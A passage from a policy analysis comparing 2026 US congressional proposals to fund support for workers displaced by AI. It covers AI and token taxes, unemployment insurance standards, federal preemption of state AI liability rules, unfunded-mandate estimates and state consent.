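In 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced several bills to support displaced workers, some of them with new taxes on the AI industry. Three propose detailed systems of support:

| | Who pays the new tax | Who spends | What reaches the states |
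|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden, benefits bill | No new tax | States on regular benefits, federal government on extended benefits | Full federal funding of extended benefits |
| Wyden, separate tax draft | Data centre operators | Federal government, on aid to workers | Unclear |
| Kelly, AI Horizon Fund | The largest technology companies | A federal fund overseen by a council | Money for higher unemployment benefits, amount unclear |
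| Casar, token tax | Large AI companies | A new agency in the Labor Department | Grants that states compete for with cities, tribes and nonprofits |

Wyden's benefits bill, a U.S. Senate draft, would set minimum standards for state unemployment insurance starting no later than January 2028. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly payment would have to be at least 75% of a worker's weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum, and that maximum would have to be at least two-thirds of the state's average wage.

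The sections that set these standards provide no money to meet them. In the hypothetical state, where insured workers earn $70,000 on average, the lowest maximum weekly benefit allowed would be $897. If the 40,000 laid-off workers earned the average, they would each draw that amount instead of the $469 assumed earlier. Over the same 15.2 weeks, their benefits would cost $546 million instead of $285 million. The state's $350 million fund would run out, and the state would have to borrow $196 million or raise payroll taxes in advance.

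The bill therefore moves the cost of recessions to the federal government but makes ordinary layoffs more expensive for states. This widens the mismatch when AI displaces workers slowly, unless Congress uses revenue from the data centre tax to cover the difference. Displaced workers would be much better off. States that now keep benefits low for fear of losing employers would also have less to fear, since their neighbours would have to meet the same standards.

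The bill contains two newer ideas. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside regular insurance, such as gig workers, and "transition wages" for people who retrain after AI displaces them. Accounts differ on how long the transition wages would last, from 26 extra weeks to two years. The separate tax draft would also end some federal tax breaks for data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets companies write off equipment faster. By reducing the federal government's own promotion of AI, this would address the cause of the mismatch more directly than any payment to states.

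Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms to finance an "AI Horizon Fund". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. A council of AI experts, including some from labour and higher education, would oversee the fund. It would pay for small-business programmes, paid routes into jobs that depend on human contact, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of former pay for 26 weeks.

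Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) sets a benefit standard close to Wyden's but has a source of money for it. Jason Goldman, a former White House official, praises the bill in an endorsement published with it because "it is paid for by the industry". Without a cap, the 40,000 workers in the hypothetical state would draw $614 million over 15.2 weeks. If the state kept paying its current $285 million, the bill's fund would have to add $329 million. The initial $30 billion would cover about two years of the extra state benefits in the earlier calculation, in which 1.7 million more Americans are out of work. Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise, so it is hard to say what the fund could afford after the initial money runs out.

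A bill from Representative Greg Casar of Texas and other House Democrats would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. While unemployment is 5% or less, a company would pay the higher of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise with unemployment. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is often mentioned alongside the token tax, has a separate bill.

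According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, all the revenue from the proposed AI tax would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration. The agency would award grants to create jobs in 17 areas, such as child care and housing, and could use up to 20% of the fund each year for training. At the lowest rate, a tax on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion, enough to pay for about 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each.

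States would have to compete for this money, so they could not count on it, and the grants would not repay them for unemployment benefits or lost tax revenue. Experience with the EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund suggests that governments with practised grant writers would do best. A formula based on each state's job losses would direct the money better.

All three bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Senate. The Democratic victories in November improve its chances, but President Trump could veto it.

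### Do taxes on AI correct the incentive?

A tax on AI affects companies more than governments. Suppose an insurer replaces $6 million in salaries with a $2 million AI subscription, and the vendor passes on a 3% tax. The insurer pays $60,000 more but still saves almost $4 million, so the tax would hardly slow its adoption of AI. If the salaries belonged to 100 claims handlers, their unemployment benefits would cost about $715,000, or almost 12 years of tax on the subscription. The tax would also apply to AI that displaces nobody, so its total revenue could still be enough to cover these benefits.

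In Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, responds to doubts about how many jobs AI will eliminate. She argues that the tax will raise little if the industry's forecasts are wrong, and that the country will need the money if they are right. The tax rate rises with unemployment, which supports her argument. But AI sales could grow quickly without large job losses, in which case the tax would raise a lot anyway. Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI companies would then pay more because of a recession they hadn't caused.

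The best economic objection to a token tax is that governments shouldn't tax what companies use to produce things. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government does better to tax incomes or consumption than production. A token tax makes a useful medical system more expensive, as well as a system that replaces claims handlers. Supporters can answer that current law already favours machines, because employers pay payroll tax on staff but can often deduct the cost of equipment immediately. A small tax on AI would offset part of that advantage. Replacing payroll tax revenue with money from another source, or ending the faster deductions as Wyden proposes, would also offset it, and lawmakers wouldn't have to define a token.

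The federal government's incentive to promote AI depends on who keeps the tax revenue. If all of it goes to states with job losses, it makes up for costs the federal government left them to bear. If Congress uses it to replace money it would have spent anyway, the federal government gains more from each additional use of AI and has more reason to promote it.

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, carries the same risk on a larger scale. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in shares, giving the government half of each company. A fund would pay dividends to the public and support services such as health care. In the speed example, if the shares raised the central government's part of the gains from 60% to 70%, the government would choose a speed of 2.3 instead of 2, and the country would lose 39 instead of breaking even. The government could use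 its voting shares to make companies more cautious, but that would reduce its income.

### Should support depend on AI?

Many labour economists would rather improve insurance for everyone who loses a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends a stronger safety net for workers who lose a job "for any reason". Officials can rarely tell whether AI caused a particular layoff, and New York's layoff notices have given them little help. An insurer may cut 100 jobs because of AI, a merger and a bad year for storms, and even its managers may not know how many of the cuts each one caused.

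A separate scheme also treats people in the same position differently. A claims handler replaced by software would get support, but her neighbour who was laid off by a failing restaurant would not. The EU's Globalisation Adjustment Fund avoids this because eligibility does not depend on the cause of the layoffs.

Defenders of separate support point out that an unemployed cook can often find similar work, while an occupation that AI takes over may not return. Blake quotes Michael Ryan, a finance expert, calling finding another job and rebuilding a career "two very different problems". This difference is a good argument for longer support during retraining. Eligibility could depend on whether vacancies in a person's old occupation are falling, which a labour office can check, rather than on why an employer cut the job.

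A government can still tax AI companies and use the revenue to improve ordinary unemployment insurance, without deciding which claimants lost their jobs to software. Kelly's higher benefits seem to work this way. Casar's tax has its own attribution problem. A company that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, would pay the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, so it would have an incentive to claim a different purpose.

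Better statistics would help whichever system a country chooses. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan Senate bill described by Osmonbekov, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. A statewide estimate can guide a grant formula even if it is too rough to decide one person's claim.

### Limits on preemption

Transfers between governments can't compensate a homeowner who has lost the right to sue. A design that deals with harm has to preserve that right or replace it with another way to claim compensation.

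Congress could set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. Federal rules on medical privacy work this way, generally leaving stricter state rules in force. A federal duty to compensate people for harm from faulty AI would protect residents of every state, and California could still demand more. The industry objects that companies would still face 50 sets of rules. Congress could answer this objection by setting one national standard for testing models and using a floor only for compensation.

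Congress could instead make preemption expire, as the Obernolte-Trahan draft would after three years. An expiry date would give states their powers back if federal rules prove weak, but Congress can extend it. In 1998 Congress banned new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date also doesn't help someone injured in the second year, unless the law lets that person sue once preemption ends. A stronger version would end preemption on the expiry date unless Congress had by then created a federal claim for victims.

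The most protective condition is that federal law displaces a state claim only where it provides a comparable remedy. Childhood vaccines are a precedent. Since 1988, people injured by them have had to apply first to a federal compensation programme, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, funds the programme, which has awarded more than $5 billion. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the law creating the programme bars claims in state courts over a vaccine's design.

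An AI version would be harder to build. A panel of doctors can list the known side effects of a vaccine, but the harms of AI range from a wrong diagnosis to a hacked company. Federal remedies can also be inadequate. A separate programme for emergency measures such as Covid-19 vaccines had received more than 13,000 claims by 2025 and paid only a few dozen. A law would therefore need to define a comparable remedy, including how much victims can recover and what they have to prove. Congress could start with injuries from medical AI, where harm is easiest to establish, and leave other claims with the states.

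### Estimating and funding mandates

The US Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act in 1995, after years of complaints from governors and mayors. The act was meant to stop Congress from passing costs to the states. It requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what a bill would cost state, local and tribal governments. If the cost of unfunded mandates exceeds a threshold, originally $50 million a year and now about $100 million, any member of the House can object to considering the bill. A simple majority can overrule the objection, and almost always has.

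Fewer than twenty laws with mandates above the threshold passed in the first two decades. They included two increases in the minimum wage, which states and cities must pay their own staff. The low number could mean that the act discourages mandates. Sponsors do sometimes change a bill after seeing the estimate. But the act's definition of a mandate also leaves out most of the ways in which the federal government promotes AI:

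| Federal measure | Is it a mandate under the act? | Costs that the estimate would include |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state taxes on AI companies | Yes | Lost state revenue |
| Ban on state liability rules for AI | Yes | Almost none |
| Broadband money tied to a state's AI laws | No, because it is a grant condition | None |
| Federal tax deduction for AI | No | None |

The budget office treats preemption as a mandate because it limits what states may do, but the act counts only what governments must spend or can no longer collect. The ban on internet access taxes exceeded the act's threshold because states lost revenue. A ban on liability rules would cost state treasuries almost nothing because victims would bear the loss, so the office would put its cost close to zero. The minimum standards in Wyden's bill would probably fall outside the act's limits too, because participation in unemployment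 insurance is legally voluntary for states, although a state that refused would expose its employers to a much higher federal tax.

Congress could widen the definition to include displacement costs and the compensation victims would lose. One objection is that nobody can forecast these sums well, as the states' estimates for data centre tax breaks showed.

A government can adjust its payments later instead of relying on the forecast. Congress could make a provisional payment when it passes a law and correct it every three years, using unemployment and tax data from the states. Someone would still have to judge how much of any change in those data the law caused, but an independent body could do this once for the whole country. Germany's connexity rules suggest that lower governments would also need the right to go to court.

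The 1995 act has survived every change of government. It probably owes some of that to how little it prevents.

### Consent

A government that can refuse a measure can protect itself without a formula. In the speed example, lower governments prefer a speed of 0.57, where they gain 11.4. At the best speed they gain only 5, so they would need to be paid at least 6.4 to agree to it. The central government gains 15.6 from the move, so it can pay this. If the central government can act alone, it chooses a speed of 2, and lower governments would have to pay it at least 15 to slow to the best speed. Who pays whom depends on whether lower governments can refuse, even if both bargains end at the same speed.

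The German Länder used such a veto to win compensation for the federal tax deduction for new equipment. But a veto also lets one government hold out for more than its losses or block a measure that would benefit everyone else. Germany avoids this by requiring a majority in the Bundesrat instead of unanimity, but a majority can outvote the Länder with the most layoffs.

US states have no such chamber, so each state would have to consent separately. Congress could offer money to states that accept a national AI standard and leave the others alone, much as the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium did. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that Congress could offer states money to expand Medicaid but could not threaten to take away their existing Medicaid money if they refused. An opt-in would therefore be legally safest, and fairest, if a state that refused lost only the new money.

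Poor states might still give up their residents' legal rights for a small grant, because the state government receives the money while a person whose medical records leak bears the loss. Requiring a state's consent protects its budget better than it protects victims, so consent works best for displacement costs, alongside a guaranteed federal remedy for harm.

The table rates each design as its supporters would probably build it:

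| Design | Aligns costs with gains? | Waste or neglect? | Must identify AI losses? | Survives a change of government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching grants | Yes, at the right rate; misses lost tax | Some relabelling | No, if they match all spending on unemployed people | Doubtful; central governments often cap them |
| Reinsurance | Little; it starts late | Low if states still pay first | No, but it misses slow losses | Fairly likely once in law |
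| Federal unemployment insurance | Partly; covers benefits only | States have less reason to place people in work | No | Likely, though benefits may shrink |
| AI levy with a trust fund | Charges companies; effect on government depends on who keeps the revenue | Grants may follow skill in applying | Not if benefits are general | Uncertain |
| Preemption with a floor | For harm, yes | Some duplicate rules | Only in each claim | Likely if both parties backed it |
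| Preemption that expires | Only if the power really returns | Victims may go unpaid meanwhile | No | Doubtful; Congress can extend it |
| Preemption with a federal remedy | For harm, yes, if the remedy is adequate | Risk of a token remedy | Only in each claim | Fairly likely if a tax funds it |
| Duty to estimate and fund mandates | Yes, if it covers AI promotion and binds | Low, but disputes over estimates | Yes, for the country as a whole | Likely if weak, uncertain if strict |
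| Consent of lower governments | Yes for budgets, not for victims | Holdouts and cheap deals | No; governments bargain over it | Very likely if constitutional |
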